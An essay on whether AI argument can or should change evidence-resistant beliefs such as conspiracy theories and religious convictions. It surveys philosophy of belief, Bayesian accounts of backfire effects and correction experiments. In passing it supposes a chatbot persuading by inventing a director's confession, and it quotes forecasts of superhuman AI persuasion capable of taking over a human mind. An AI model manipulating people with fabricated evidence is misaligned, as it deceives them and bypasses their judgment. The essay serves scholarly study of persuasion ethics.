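# How far AI argument can change beliefs that do not respond to evidence, and whether it should

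## What it means for a belief to resist evidence

Evidence-resistant beliefs are ones that people keep even when they encounter evidence against them. Religious convictions, conspiracy theories and moral absolutes are the usual examples. For example, a man might believe that NASA staged the 1969 moon landing in a film studio. His best evidence is the flag, which seems to flutter in the footage although the moon has no wind. A chatbot tells him that the astronauts hung the flag from a horizontal rod, that they set the cloth swinging when they twisted the pole into the ground, and that it kept swinging because there was no air to slow it. The man can't find fault with this explanation, but he still believes that NASA faked the landing.

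Whether a better arguer could have changed his mind is a question about psychology, which experiments can help to answer. Whether anyone should try to change it is an ethical question that no experiment will settle. The answers can differ. A chatbot might persuade him by inventing a confession from a film director, and most people would call that wrong even though he ended up with a true belief. It might also argue with complete honesty and fail to persuade him. Much of the ethics depends on autonomy, a person's standing and ability to form beliefs and run their life by their own judgment. Both questions have become practical now that AI systems out-persuade expert humans in controlled tests, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

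### Belief, degree of belief and worldview

In philosophy, to believe something is to take it to be the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives mundane examples, such as the beliefs that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. In everyday English and several other languages, "I believe that" often signals a strong, faith-like conviction, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Belief* points out. The philosophical sense includes both these convictions and mundane beliefs.

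A degree of belief is a number that measures how confident a person is that a claim is true. On the standard scale, 0 means certainty that the claim is false, 1 means certainty that it is true, and 0.5 means the person thinks it equally likely to be true or false. One way to find the number is through betting. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed should pay up to $0.75 for a ticket worth $1 if it is open and nothing if it is closed, so their degree of belief that it is open is 0.75.

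An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that believing something is more than assigning it a high probability. A person with one ticket in a huge fair lottery may put the chance of losing at 0.9999 without believing outright that the ticket will lose. The same person may believe that their son is at school, even though they are less confident of that. So a drop in the probability someone assigns to a claim does not by itself show that they have stopped believing it.

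A worldview is a connected set of beliefs and values through which a person interprets events, such as a religion or an ideology. One person may hold the belief that the moon landings were faked as a stray opinion, while another holds it as part of a worldview in which every official statement is probably a lie. Researchers usually find out which by asking. In *Just the Facts*, a set of experiments on conspiracy beliefs, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had participants rate how important their theory was to their "personal beliefs or understanding of the world", from 0 (not at all) to 8 (extremely).

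### "Did not move" and "could not move"

The man with the flag did not change his mind, but that does not show that he cannot. Much pessimism about argument depends on assuming that it does.

A belief is evidence-resistant if in practice it doesn't change when its holder meets contrary evidence. It is evidence-responsive if its holder is able to revise it rationally when given relevant evidence. A belief can be both, because people don't always exercise an ability they have. In *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, the philosopher Carolina Flores explains that factors such as distraction, social pressure or a wish to keep the belief can mask the ability to revise it. Flores elsewhere compares this to a runner who can run ten kilometres in under forty minutes but rarely does, because they are rarely rested, calm and motivated enough on the day.

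Clinical delusions are the hard case for this view because patients hold on to them despite clear evidence against them. Flores argues that most patients are still able to respond to evidence. Many work to avoid counter-evidence, which they would have little reason to do if it could not affect their beliefs. Some also give up their delusions in cognitive behavioural therapy, in which patient and therapist examine the evidence together.

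Flores goes further and holds that a state of mind wholly unable to respond to evidence would not be a belief at all. Other philosophers would let such states count. Nobody needs to settle that dispute in order to study persuasion, because the useful question is about particular people: does this believer have the ability, and what would it take to bring it out? (What does the masking is a matter for theories of belief.)

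One clear case of a person revising a belief for good reasons shows that they were able to respond to evidence about it. A failed argument shows much less, because the argument may have been poor, aimed at the wrong reason, or badly timed. Repeated failure with good arguments under good conditions is some evidence that the person lacks this ability, though never quite proof. A reported change of mind doesn't always show the ability either, since a person may report one because the chatbot flattered them or because they wanted the conversation to end.

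Both terms are neutral here. The philosopher Mona Simion uses "resistance to evidence" more strictly, for a malfunction in which a thinker ignores good, easily available evidence. In the neutral sense, a woman who knows that vaccines do not cause autism and does not change her mind after a slick presentation of misleading studies also has an evidence-resistant belief, and she is right to keep it. In *The Revisability View of Belief*, Helton draws a related distinction between the claim that beliefs do respond to evidence and the claim that they ought to.

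### Facts, claims that are hard to test, and values

People refuse to give up beliefs such as "NASA staged the moon landing", "a god exists" and "this land may never be sold". Evidence bears on each in a different way, so a method that works on one may not work on another.

Whether NASA staged the moon landing is a question of fact. If it did, the rocks said to be from the moon came from somewhere else, and many people have kept a secret for more than half a century. Anyone can check these things or trust someone who has. A determined believer can explain away each finding, for example by saying the rocks are fake, but each explanation adds another claim that somebody can check. The aim of arguing against the belief is also clear, because the belief is false and a person who weighs the evidence well will come to doubt it.

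Other claims are about how things are but are very hard to test. *The preference for belief, issue polarization, and echo challenges* contrasts two claims about a government that used fake social media accounts to influence another country's election. Investigators can check whether the campaign happened by tracing the accounts and reading the posts. Whether it decided the election is much harder to check, because no record shows how people would have voted without it. The existence of a god is even harder to test. People offer evidence, such as the order in nature on one side and the amount of suffering on the other, but they disagree about how much it should count, and a believer can fit almost any observation to the claim. Someone who hears a strong argument against God and keeps their faith may therefore be weighing the evidence differently, whereas the man with the flag has run out of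 replies.

Values resist evidence for a different reason. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume*, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher held that statements of moral obligation cannot simply be deduced from statements of fact. A survey of a piece of land, for example, cannot by itself show whether it would be wrong for the owners to sell it. Evidence can still matter when a value depends on factual beliefs. If a family refuses to sell because they believe their ancestors are buried there, a dig that finds no graves removes a reason for refusing, but it would have no bearing on a belief that the land itself is holy. Researchers call a value sacred when its holder refuses to trade it for money or other material goods.

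In *The development of reasoning about beliefs*, the psychologists Heiphetz, Spelke and colleagues (2013) asked whether two people who disagree can both be right. Two children who disagree about whether germs are big or small can't both be right, but they can if they disagree about which colour is prettiest. Heiphetz and colleagues proposed that religious and other ideological beliefs share features of both facts and preferences. A family that calls its land holy would not agree that the buyer is equally right, so to the family this value seems much more like a fact than a matter of taste.

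The sorting applies to single claims, not whole outlooks. A religion may teach that the earth is six thousand years old, that God exists and that nobody may work on the sabbath, but geology bears directly only on the age of the earth. People also dispute where a claim belongs. *Metacognitive Labeling of Contentious Claims* raises the possibility that partisans not only doubt an unwelcome claim but also come to see it as less a matter of fact. The man with the flag might similarly give up "NASA staged it" but keep most of his outlook by falling back on "well, you can't trust governments", which is much harder to test.

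### Persuasion, manipulation and superhuman argument

Persuasion is influence on what other people think or do. *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) follows earlier work in dividing it into rational persuasion, which relies on reason, evidence and sound argument, and manipulation, which covertly targets weak points in how a person makes decisions. In arguments about belief, rational persuasion offers reasons that the person can inspect and reject, while manipulation deceives the person or bypasses their judgment. The chatbot that explains the rod in the flag is using rational persuasion, and the invented confession is manipulation. Some cases are hard to classify, such as a long run of accurate claims that arrives faster than anyone could check it. It contains no lie, but the person has little chance to inspect the reasons.

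An argument is superhuman if it persuades people more than the best human arguers do under the same conditions. Suppose the best human debater lowers listeners' confidence in a claim by 5 points out of 100 and an AI system lowers it by 7. The AI's argument is superhuman, though most of the listeners may still believe what they believed before. Outperforming people in typed conversation between strangers also doesn't show what would happen in a sermon or at a family dinner.

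Writers on AI risk often mean something much stronger by "persuasion". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks (2025)* compares superhuman persuasion to an intelligent adult talking a child into acting against the child's own interests. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI (2025)* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who expects "superhuman persuasion" well before AI is superhuman in general intelligence. It also quotes the claim that a mind faster and better than ours could probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. These are forecasts about future systems, so an experiment in which an AI beats a champion debater by a few points neither confirms nor refutes them.

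### How researchers measure a change of mind

In a debunking dialogue, an AI argues against a belief that the participant has stated in their own words. Costello and colleagues asked each participant to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and to say why. A language model condensed the answer into one statement, and the participant rated their confidence in it before and after the conversation, on a slider from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). Hackenburg and colleagues measured political opinions by averaging three 0–100 ratings of a policy position. One step on such a scale is a percentage point (pp). A fall from 80 to 64 is 16 points, or a fifth of the starting figure, so the same result can sound quite different depending on which number a report gives.

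The statement needs careful wording because it may combine a belief with the evidence for it. Suppose the man's statement reads "NASA staged the moon landing, as the waving flag proves". After the chatbot's explanation, he may lower his rating because he no longer thinks the flag proves it, even though he is still just as sure that the landing was staged. To check for this, Costello and colleagues gave some participants a statement that left out their own evidence. Explaining their reasons can also make people doubt a belief before any argument begins, so another group gave their first rating before setting out their evidence in detail.

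A rating can fall for reasons unrelated to the argument. Studies of this kind include only people who start fairly high on the scale. Some of them will have given a higher rating than they usually would, so their second rating will tend to be lower, an effect called regression to the mean. To account for this, the studies include a control group, chosen at random, who chat with an AI about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. If ratings fall by 18 points after the argument and by 2 points after the chat about pets, researchers attribute 16 points of the drop to the argument.

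Researchers question participants again later, since people's answers may change as the conversation fades from memory. Hackenburg and colleagues waited between five and ten months. Follow-ups have their own weakness, because some people never reply, and those who do may differ from those who don't.

Even a well-measured average can hide most of what we want to know. As an example, we can take three groups of 100 believers who all start at 80, and ignore the drift.

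| Invented group | What happens | Average afterwards | People below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small shift in everyone | All 100 fall to 64 | 64 | 0 |
| Collapse in a few | 20 fall to 0, 80 stay at 80 | 64 | 20 |
| Mixed | 30 fall to 20, 50 stay at 80, 20 rise to 90 | 64 | 30 |

Belief falls by an average of 16 points in each group. In the first, everybody is a little less sure and nobody has changed sides. In the second, one person in five has lost the belief entirely after the argument, and the rest haven't changed. In the mixed group, 20 people became more convinced. Researchers call it a backfire effect when a correction makes people believe the corrected claim more strongly.

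*Causal quartets* (Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy, 2023) uses graphs to show that the same average effect can come from very different individual effects. In one example, a drug raises a survival rate by 25 percentage points. The simplest reading is that the drug saves a quarter of the patients and makes no difference to the rest, so the average in any trial depends on which patients took part. The average effect of AI argument on beliefs likewise depends on who takes part, so a result from people who volunteer for online surveys may not apply to people who would never agree to discuss their beliefs with an AI.

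One remedy is to count how many people who began above 50 ended below it, as Costello and colleagues did alongside their averages. That would tell the invented groups apart, but it counts a slip from 51 to 49 as a change of mind and leaves out a drop from 100 to 51. Looking at each person's change also helps, but only partly, because no one can observe how the man with the flag would have moved his slider after twenty minutes talking about cats and dogs instead. His fall therefore combines the effect of the argument with whatever he would have done anyway.

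## Theories of why a good argument may leave a believer unmoved

A person may be unable to fault an argument and still not change their mind. Some philosophers and psychologists hold that fear, tiredness or loyalty interferes with the person's ability to weigh evidence. Others hold that the supposed belief is really another state of mind, closer to make-believe, or that the person sensibly trusts other people's judgement more than their own. The argument may also rest on assumptions the person doesn't share. How much a superhuman arguer could do depends on which explanation is right, since a better argument helps only if the quality of the argument was the problem.

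### Masks on the ability to respond

Flores holds that anyone with a belief must be able to revise it rationally, and she bases this on what the word "belief" is useful for. People need to know which of each other's attitudes they can hope to change by offering evidence, and calling an attitude a belief tells others that it is worth trying. Even a honeybee has the ability she means, since it revises its map of the area after following another bee's dance about where the pollen is. Caterpillars lack it. They find food by climbing towards the light, and will climb down and starve if someone puts a lamp at the foot of the tree.

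Flores (2021), in *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness*, uses cases of delusion to argue that people keep the ability to respond to evidence even in extreme cases. She describes two patients who each believed that they were dead. An examiner asked one of them, LU, how she had known that her grandmother was dead. LU answered that her grandmother's eyes were closed and that she did not move. LU accepted that she herself was moving and talking, began to have doubts, and had lost the delusion within a week. The other patient, J.K., agreed that people who can feel their hearts beating are normally alive, but said that her own case was unique. LU's case is only suggestive, since most delusions pass with time and she might have recovered anyway.

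Flores thinks that in many delusions a strange experience masks the ability to respond to evidence. People with the Capgras delusion, for instance, believe that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. A common explanation is that each time they see the person, they recognise the face but don't have the feelings that used to come with it. A single argument would then have to counter an experience that recurs every day.

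If Flores is right, a superhuman arguer will gain little by finding better evidence for someone who isn't held back by a lack of it. It may gain more by being patient, picking a calm moment and letting the person concede a point in private. But it can't replace the friends someone loses by changing their mind. Therapy for delusions gives some idea of how large the gains might be. Flores reports that most measured effects are small to medium, and that in many cases the treatment does not work at all.

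The weak point of this account is that anyone can explain a failed argument afterwards by supposing a mask that nobody saw. Flores proposes a test, under which an attitude is not a belief if it could stay unchanged when the person receives relevant evidence in suitable conditions and without masks. But to apply it, researchers need some way of detecting a mask other than the failure itself. Flores also argues that patients would not avoid evidence that had no effect on them, but she acknowledges gaps in this argument. People might avoid evidence because they don't want to find out how impervious they are, and evidence that would affect them a little might still affect them less than it should.

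Smithies, Lennon and Samuels, in *Delusions and Madmen*, argue that a believer need not be even minimally rational. They imagine a Capgras patient who is utterly convinced that someone close to him has been replaced by an impostor, although his conviction has no basis in evidence and plays no sensible part in anything he says or does. They think he still has a belief, but nobody could expect an argument to change his mind. The patient is imaginary, however, and they accept that real delusions keep some minimal sensitivity to evidence, so their objection bears more on the definition of belief than on the prospects of persuasion.

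### Religious credence as a different attitude

Van Leeuwen (2014), in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, argues that the word "belief" covers at least two attitudes, much as the word "jade" covers two minerals. Van Leeuwen, in *Religion as Make-Believe*, turns this into a general account of religious and political commitment. He gives factual belief four marks, which the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, illustrates with beer in a fridge:

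- It is involuntary. Someone who looks in the fridge and sees beer can't help believing that it is there.
- It is vulnerable to evidence. If they look again and find no beer, the belief goes.
- It guides action in any setting where it is relevant.
- It supplies the background for other attitudes. Someone who imagines a thirsty guest opening the fridge will imagine the guest noticing the beer.

Van Leeuwen thinks many people hold doctrines such as the Trinity with an attitude he calls religious credence. (Philosophers also use "credence" to mean a degree of belief.) On his account, people in some sense choose a religious credence, keep it whatever the evidence, and act on it mainly in religious settings. He cites research by Astuti and Harris among the Vezo of Madagascar, who treat their ancestors as real and powerful when building tombs or interpreting dreams, but in other settings think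 of death as total annihilation.

Van Leeuwen, in *Do religious “beliefs” respond to evidence?*, defines the second mark, vulnerability to evidence, more exactly. An attitude is vulnerable if it tends to disappear, whether or not the person wants it to, when it conflicts with what they perceive, when they realise that it leads to a contradiction, or when it conflicts with other attitudes that are vulnerable to evidence. The condition "whether or not the person wants it to" excludes hypotheses, which people choose to drop when the evidence goes against them.

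Believers often cite evidence, such as the Gospels or a narrow escape from a storm. Van Leeuwen thinks they are usually playing what he calls the Evidence Game, in which these things serve as props, much as a banana serves as a telephone in a child's game. They may not realise they are playing. In his account, a credence resists argument because it marks someone as a loyal member of a group, and it would be a poor mark of loyalty if a good counterargument could remove it. He thinks any claim that becomes a badge of identity can resist argument in the same way, including claims about climate change.

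On this account, an AI could win every argument about a doctrine without changing the believer's credence. It might do better by appealing to something other than evidence about the doctrine. Van Leeuwen cites a study by Sauvayre of people who left cults, in which a conflict of values set off the final stage of doubt in 71% of cases. A member might conclude, for example, that the guru had behaved immorally. However, this finding doesn't support only Van Leeuwen's account, because a guru's dishonesty is also a good reason to doubt what he taught.

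Schwitzgebel accepts that some people fit Van Leeuwen's description. Someone may say at a Passover meal that God spared the firstborn sons, and readily agree afterwards that it never happened. But he doubts that such people are typical, and Van Leeuwen offers no systematic evidence of how many there are. Believers who are merely unsure would behave in much the same way. One member of an evangelical church described a shock from a coffeemaker as a demonic attack, but also repaired the machine. Van Leeuwen takes the repair as a sign that the member held no factual belief in the demon. Schwitzgebel points out that someone who is 75% sure about the demon still has good reason to check the wiring.

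Schwitzgebel also asks why people feel any strain between their religion and their other beliefs. Nobody feels torn when they believe that the earth is billions of years old and imagine that it is young. If religious credence were like imagining, a believer could accept geology and still hold a religious credence that the earth is young, without discomfort. He expects that most people can't. Creationists tend to say that the scientists are wrong, and believers who accept the science tend to read the creation story as a myth or metaphor. He offers this as a conjecture that researchers could test, but it fits creationists' public behaviour better than the idea of two separate attitudes does.

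Believers' accounts of their own reasons don't settle whether Van Leeuwen's theory is right. Metz, Liquin and Lombrozo (2023), in *Distinct Profiles for Beliefs About Religion Versus Science*, questioned 707 people over three studies. In the first, participants gave evidence and "making sense of things" as their main reasons for both religious and scientific beliefs, although a religious cue made them readier to endorse ethical and other non-scientific reasons. Van Leeuwen can reply that those who cited evidence were playing the Evidence Game. But if every appeal to evidence counts as play, nothing a believer says could count against his theory. Ordinary people do seem to recognise something like his distinction. *Evidence for multiple kinds of belief in theory of mind* reports that 1,843 American adults treated beliefs that track the truth differently from beliefs that signal membership.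 But this finding concerns how people interpret each other, and they might draw the distinction even if everyone had only one kind of belief.

### Trusting people who know more

The psychologist Joseph Sommer thinks one kind of belief is enough to explain why some beliefs respond to evidence less than others, and that the difference lies in where the evidence is. Sommer (2026), in *In the Mind or in the World?*, calls evidence local when the believer can examine it directly. Anyone can look in the fridge to see whether there is beer, so people soon agree about it. The evidence about a government's economic policy or the origins of a religion is scattered among archives, laboratories and other people's experience, and each of us holds only a small part of it. We usually receive the conclusion without the reasoning behind it. A believer who doesn't know the reasons for a conclusion is hard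 to refute, because an opponent has no specific reasons to rebut.

Trust in experts can make it reasonable to keep a belief despite an argument one can't answer. Suppose a churchgoer hears an AI's argument against the resurrection and can't answer it. She knows that theologians have studied the question for centuries and assumes they have answered this argument. If she trusts them more than the AI, she has good reason to keep her belief. Most people who accept that vaccines are safe would do the same if a well-prepared sceptic showed them a statistical analysis they couldn't follow.

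Levy (2026), in *Belief and the failure to act or infer*, agrees that there is one kind of belief but thinks that trust explains more than locality does. His best example is the Monty Hall problem, in which a game show prize lies behind one of three doors. The contestant picks a door, the host opens one of the others to show that it is empty, and the contestant may then switch. Most people think that switching makes no difference, but it raises the chance of winning to two thirds. When Marilyn vos Savant explained this in a magazine, she received more than 10,000 letters deriding her, some from people with doctorates in mathematics. Her readers had all the evidence but lacked the skill to interpret it, and Levy concludes that those who could not follow her explanation should have taken her word for it.

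Someone who relies on experts in this way should resist most arguments from elsewhere. According to Levy, they should change their minds only on strong evidence that the experts are unreliable, or that they were wrong about what the experts think. So a superhuman arguer would achieve little by attacking the doctrine itself. It would do better to show the churchgoer that theologians she respects disagree with her, or to become a source she trusts as much as those theologians. An AI she trusted that much could change her beliefs a great deal even with a poor argument.

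Trust can be misplaced. A cult member who defers to a guru is reasoning in much the same way as a patient who defers to a doctor. Levy (2024), in *Believing in Shmeliefs*, accepts that testimony from a source people consider authoritative can do much to justify beliefs that look bizarre to outsiders. Flores objects to interpreting every odd belief as rational, because then nobody could criticise anyone for believing badly. But she does not object to all stubbornness, and in *Identity-protective reasoning* (Flores 2025) she defends some reasoning that protects a social identity. For predicting what an AI could do, however, whether a person trusts a source matters more than whether the source deserves it.

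Some people who seem immune to argument may not hold the belief they profess. This could explain why so few people acted on "Pizzagate", the theory that senior Democrats were abusing children at a named pizzeria in Washington, which neither locality nor trust explains. Levy estimates that, if the polls were right, several hundred thousand believers lived within easy driving distance, including some police officers. He suspects that many who said they believed the theory did not. When researchers showed Americans photographs of the crowds at the Trump and Obama inaugurations and asked which had more people, a substantial minority of Trump voters picked the Trump photograph, presumably to show support, since the Obama crowd was plainly larger. In another survey, 104 people endorsed an invented theory that the Canadian army was breeding giant, super-intelligent raccoons to invade nearby countries,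 and 68% of them also called man-made global warming a hoax.

### Hinges and deep disagreement

People in ordinary disagreements still agree about a lot. *Rationally Maintaining a Worldview* (Ranalli, 2020) gives the example of diners who disagree about each person's share of a bill after a 20% tip. They accept the same arithmetic and the same receipt, so they can redo the sum together and find the mistake.

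In notes written shortly before his death in 1951, published as *On Certainty*, the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein compared some convictions to the hinges on which a door turns. They have to stay fixed for us to question anything else. A historian who disputes the date of a battle takes it for granted that the world existed before she was born. If she doubted that, she could not use a document or a ruin as evidence for the date.

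Robert Fogelin applied the idea to public controversies in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985). He argued that people can reason together only against a background of shared beliefs and preferences. In a deep disagreement, the two sides differ over the background itself. His examples include abortion, where people may agree on the biology and still disagree about whether a fetus has the moral standing of a person. Fogelin concluded that argument cannot resolve such disputes, even when both sides are informed, consistent and free of prejudice, because each uses premises that the other has no reason to accept.

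*Religious credences as hinges* (2025), a commentary on Van Leeuwen's book, points out that his religious credences closely resemble hinges, but it reaches a different conclusion about whether they are rational. If trust in God is a hinge, a believer who keeps it against the evidence is not necessarily more unreasonable than the historian who refuses to doubt the past. Flores suggests that if some attitudes really are beyond revision, they may be hinges and not beliefs.

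A superhuman arguer would have no advantage in a truly deep disagreement, because its skill lies in leading people from premises they already accept to new conclusions. It might still change the person in some other way. "At the end of reasons comes persuasion," Wittgenstein wrote, giving the example of missionaries converting people. Such a conversion would not be rational persuasion, because the convert would have been given no reasons that they could examine and reject.

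But it is hard to know when a disagreement is that deep, because an outside observer can't easily tell a hinge from a belief that nobody has yet argued against well. Wittgenstein's own examples of what everybody took for granted included the belief that nobody had ever been on the moon, which became false in 1969, the year *On Certainty* was published. He had allowed for such changes, and compared our fixed convictions to a river bed, which guides the water but shifts over time. The philosopher Richard Feldman also replied to Fogelin that two people who run out of shared premises can still rationally suspend judgement.

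### What probability theory allows

Many of these ideas fit into one calculation. It starts from the Quine–Duhem thesis, named after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine and the physicist Pierre Duhem, which says that nobody tests a claim by itself. A prediction follows only from the claim together with auxiliary assumptions, for instance that the instruments work and the witnesses are honest. If the prediction fails, the claim or at least one of the assumptions is false, but logic alone does not show which. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers blamed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They later explained Mercury's orbit the same way and searched for a planet called Vulcan, but Vulcan does not exist, and the fault was in Newton's theory.

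In *How to never be wrong* (2019), the psychologist Samuel Gershman uses probability to work out which belief a person should doubt when evidence conflicts with a claim they hold. Someone who is very sure of the claim and less sure of an auxiliary assumption should mostly doubt the assumption. When the evidence comes from other people, that assumption is usually that they are honest.

Suppose a man is 95% sure that NASA staged the moon landing. A source tells him that an independent laboratory has confirmed that NASA's rocks came from the moon. He thinks the source is either trustworthy or hostile. A trustworthy source would have an 8% chance of reporting this if the landing was staged, since laboratories make mistakes, and an 80% chance if it was real. A hostile source wants him to believe the landing was real whether or not it was, so it would have an 80% chance of reporting this in both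 cases.

Suppose first that his trust is 0.9, meaning that he gives the source a 0.9 chance of being trustworthy. If H is true, the chance of hearing E is 0.9 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.152. If H is false, it is 0.8. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives his new degree of belief:

(0.95 × 0.152) ÷ (0.95 × 0.152 + 0.05 × 0.8) ≈ 0.78

Now suppose his trust is only 0.1. If H is true, the chance of hearing E is 0.1 × 0.08 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.728, close to the 0.8 he would expect if H were false. E is therefore weak evidence for him, and his belief falls only to about 0.945. His trust falls much further, from 0.1 to about 0.016, because he is almost certain that the landing was staged, and a trustworthy source would probably not have reported E if it was.

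He may also think that a hostile source tries harder when it has something to hide. He might put the chance that it would report E at 0.9 if the landing was staged (H) and 0.5 if it was real. At trust 0.1, he should then expect to hear E with a chance of 0.818 if H is true and 0.53 if it is false. E now supports H, and his belief in H rises to about 0.967.

| Trust before | Belief after, if a hostile source reports E equally often either way | Trust after, in that case | Belief after, if a hostile source reports E more often when H is true |
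|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 0.945 | 0.016 | 0.967 |

With these figures, belief rises whenever trust starts below about 0.36. A backfire effect can therefore be rational, given what the person already assumes, though how often corrections backfire is a question for experiments. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp, 2014) works out when the same evidence can rationally move two people's beliefs in opposite directions. If the two agree about how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis, and differ only in how probable they find the hypotheses, their beliefs must move in the same direction. Their beliefs can move apart if another factor, such as the source's honesty, affects how they read the evidence. In the paper's experiment, people tended to revise their beliefs in the directions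 that the theory predicts.

Better evidence helps a superhuman arguer surprisingly little. Suppose a trustworthy source would never report E if the landing was staged, so that the 0.08 in the basic version of the example becomes 0. The trusting man's belief would then fall to about 0.66 instead of 0.78. The distrustful man's would still be about 0.945, and no number of further reports from the same source would lower it noticeably. To move him, the AI must either earn his trust or point him to something he can check for himself. For example, he can hang a cloth from a rod in his own garden, twist the pole and see how the cloth moves.

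The calculation takes the man's belief of 0.95 and his trust of 0.1 as given, so it does not show that he had good reason for either. Researchers can make almost any reaction look rational if they are free to choose the starting numbers, so the account is worth little unless they measure trust before the argument begins. People may also misapply the calculation. The man can treat the source's next report with more suspicion, but if he uses his new, lower trust to discount E again, he counts the same disagreement twice.

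Flores accepts that people revise beliefs in roughly this way when nothing masks their ability to respond to evidence. She treats polarisation as a sign that something is masking that ability, because she thinks probability alone cannot easily explain it. The results of Jern and his colleagues show that polarisation is not always such a sign, since some people who move apart after seeing the same evidence do so because they trust different sources.

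### Reasons to distrust a brilliant arguer

A believer who trusts the arguer's honesty may still doubt his own ability to judge the argument. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes this doubt in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. He read the books of Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history to fit a series of cosmic disasters, and found them convincing. He then found the critics convincing, and then Velikovsky's replies. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, who argued almost as well for theories that could not all be true. He concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones on this subject, so finding an argument convincing was no evidence that it was right. That meant he should ignore such arguments and keep his earlier view, which was to trust the historians.

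This reasoning applies more strongly the better the arguer is. If an ordinary debater can produce a case we can't answer 60% of the time when they are right and 10% of the time when they are wrong, being stumped by them is six times as likely when they are right. A man who is 95% sure that NASA staged the landing should then drop to 76%. If an AI can do it 99% of the time when it is right and 95% of the time when it is wrong, being stumped by it is almost no evidence, and he should drop only to about 94.8%. He can discount the AI's argument without suspecting it of lying, as long as he thinks it could have made an equally good case for the other side.

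This would be an odd obstacle for a superhuman arguer, because every demonstration of its skill would give people more reason to discount its arguments. But they would have reason to discount only the fact that an argument is convincing. Someone who can check each step, as in a short proof, doesn't need to consider how clever the author is. People would also still have reason to be persuaded by an AI with a long record of arguing only for what turned out to be true, since it would rarely make a convincing case for anything false.

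Anyone who ignores every persuasive argument is also stuck with the beliefs they had when they adopted that policy, many of which came from persuasive people. The man with the flag may have picked up his theory from a well-made video. If he distrusts the chatbot because it could make anything sound plausible, he should distrust the video for the same reason.

### Observations that would tell these explanations apart

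All these explanations are consistent with a belief that barely changes, so counting how many people an AI persuades won't distinguish between them. Experimenters would learn more by keeping the argument the same and changing something else.

One way to test these theories is to change who delivers the argument. If the churchgoer's resistance depends on whom she trusts, she should move much further when the same argument comes from someone whose judgement she respects. Van Leeuwen holds that religious credences respond to special authorities such as priests and gurus, so a priest who moved her would fit both his theory and Levy's. A better test for a creationist would be a geologist from the creationist's own family, who has expertise and goodwill but no religious authority. Levy would expect the geologist to have some effect, and Van Leeuwen would expect very little.

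Researchers could also measure trust in the AI before and after it fails to persuade. In the worked example, the distrustful man's belief hardly changes while his trust falls by more than four fifths. A fall like that would suggest that people blame the source. Someone who was too tired or upset to follow the argument would have no particular reason to trust the AI less. That person might be persuaded if the AI repeated the argument on a better day, or without friends watching, as Flores would predict.

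When a belief changes, it matters how far the change spreads. Factual beliefs inform a person's other conclusions and actions, so someone who truly stops believing the moon landing was staged should also revise what he thinks about the astronauts and the rocks. If only his rating changes, he may have been reporting a credence, or saying whatever suited the occasion. But Levy cautions that people can sincerely accept a theory without seeing what follows from it. Even those with some college education about evolution often reason in ways that contradict it, because they have grasped little more than that all life has a common ancestor. Absurd survey items, such as the one about raccoons, can help identify people who aren't answering seriously.

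To test for learned helplessness, experimenters could tell half the participants that a coin toss decided which side the AI would argue. Those participants should discount the arguments they have to take on trust and give full weight to those they can check on the spot.

The idea that some convictions are hinges is the hardest to confirm, because repeated failure to change a conviction never quite proves that it is fixed. The idea is easier to refute in a particular case. If a believer gives up a conviction for a reason, and would otherwise have kept it, then it was not fixed for them.

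## Experiments that correct false beliefs, and the dispute over backfire

Researchers were testing how people respond to corrections long before chatbots could deliver them. In a typical experiment, everyone reads a false claim, some also read a few sentences explaining why it is false, and then everyone says how strongly they believe it. For years the most famous result was the backfire effect, in which people who read the correction believed the claim more strongly than those who didn't. Later experiments have found very little of it. Corrections usually reduce belief in the false claim, but only partly and temporarily, and people can accept a correction without changing their minds about much else.

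### The Iraq weapons experiment

In 2005, many Americans still believed that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction just before the US invasion two years earlier. Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in *When Corrections Fail*, gave 130 undergraduates at a Catholic university in the Midwest a mock news story about a real campaign speech in which President George W. Bush spoke of the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. Some students read a version that went on to describe the Duelfer Report, the official US investigation, which had found no stockpiles and no active weapons programme.

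The students then rated a statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). According to the statement, Iraq had large stockpiles and an active weapons programme right before the invasion, but Saddam hid or destroyed the weapons before American forces arrived. Among the 97 students who were not conservatives, agreement was 22% without the correction and 13% with it. Among the 33 conservatives, agreement was 32% without the correction and 64% with it.

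Nyhan and Reifler thought the conservatives had argued against the correction in their own minds. On their account, people look for replies to an unwelcome fact, and those who think of enough replies may end up with more reasons for their belief than they started with. Nyhan and Reifler doubted that distrust of the media could explain the result, since a distrustful reader should ignore the correction. But in the probability model described earlier, a reader who is suspicious enough can reasonably become more confident in the false belief.

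The evidence was thin because only 33 conservatives were split between the two groups, so the gap depended on the answers of a handful of students. When Nyhan and Reifler ran the test again in spring 2006, with 197 students and a simpler statement, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons. Among students who had named Iraq as the country's most important problem, the correction had no significant effect on conservatives, but only eight of these students placed themselves right of centre.

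The 2006 round did produce one backfire effect, on tax. Among the 60 conservatives, 36% of those who saw no correction agreed that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue, compared with 67% of those who saw one. Nyhan and Reifler also corrected a mistake they expected to find among liberals, that Bush had banned stem cell research. Conservatives and moderates accepted the correction, but it made no significant difference to what liberals believed.

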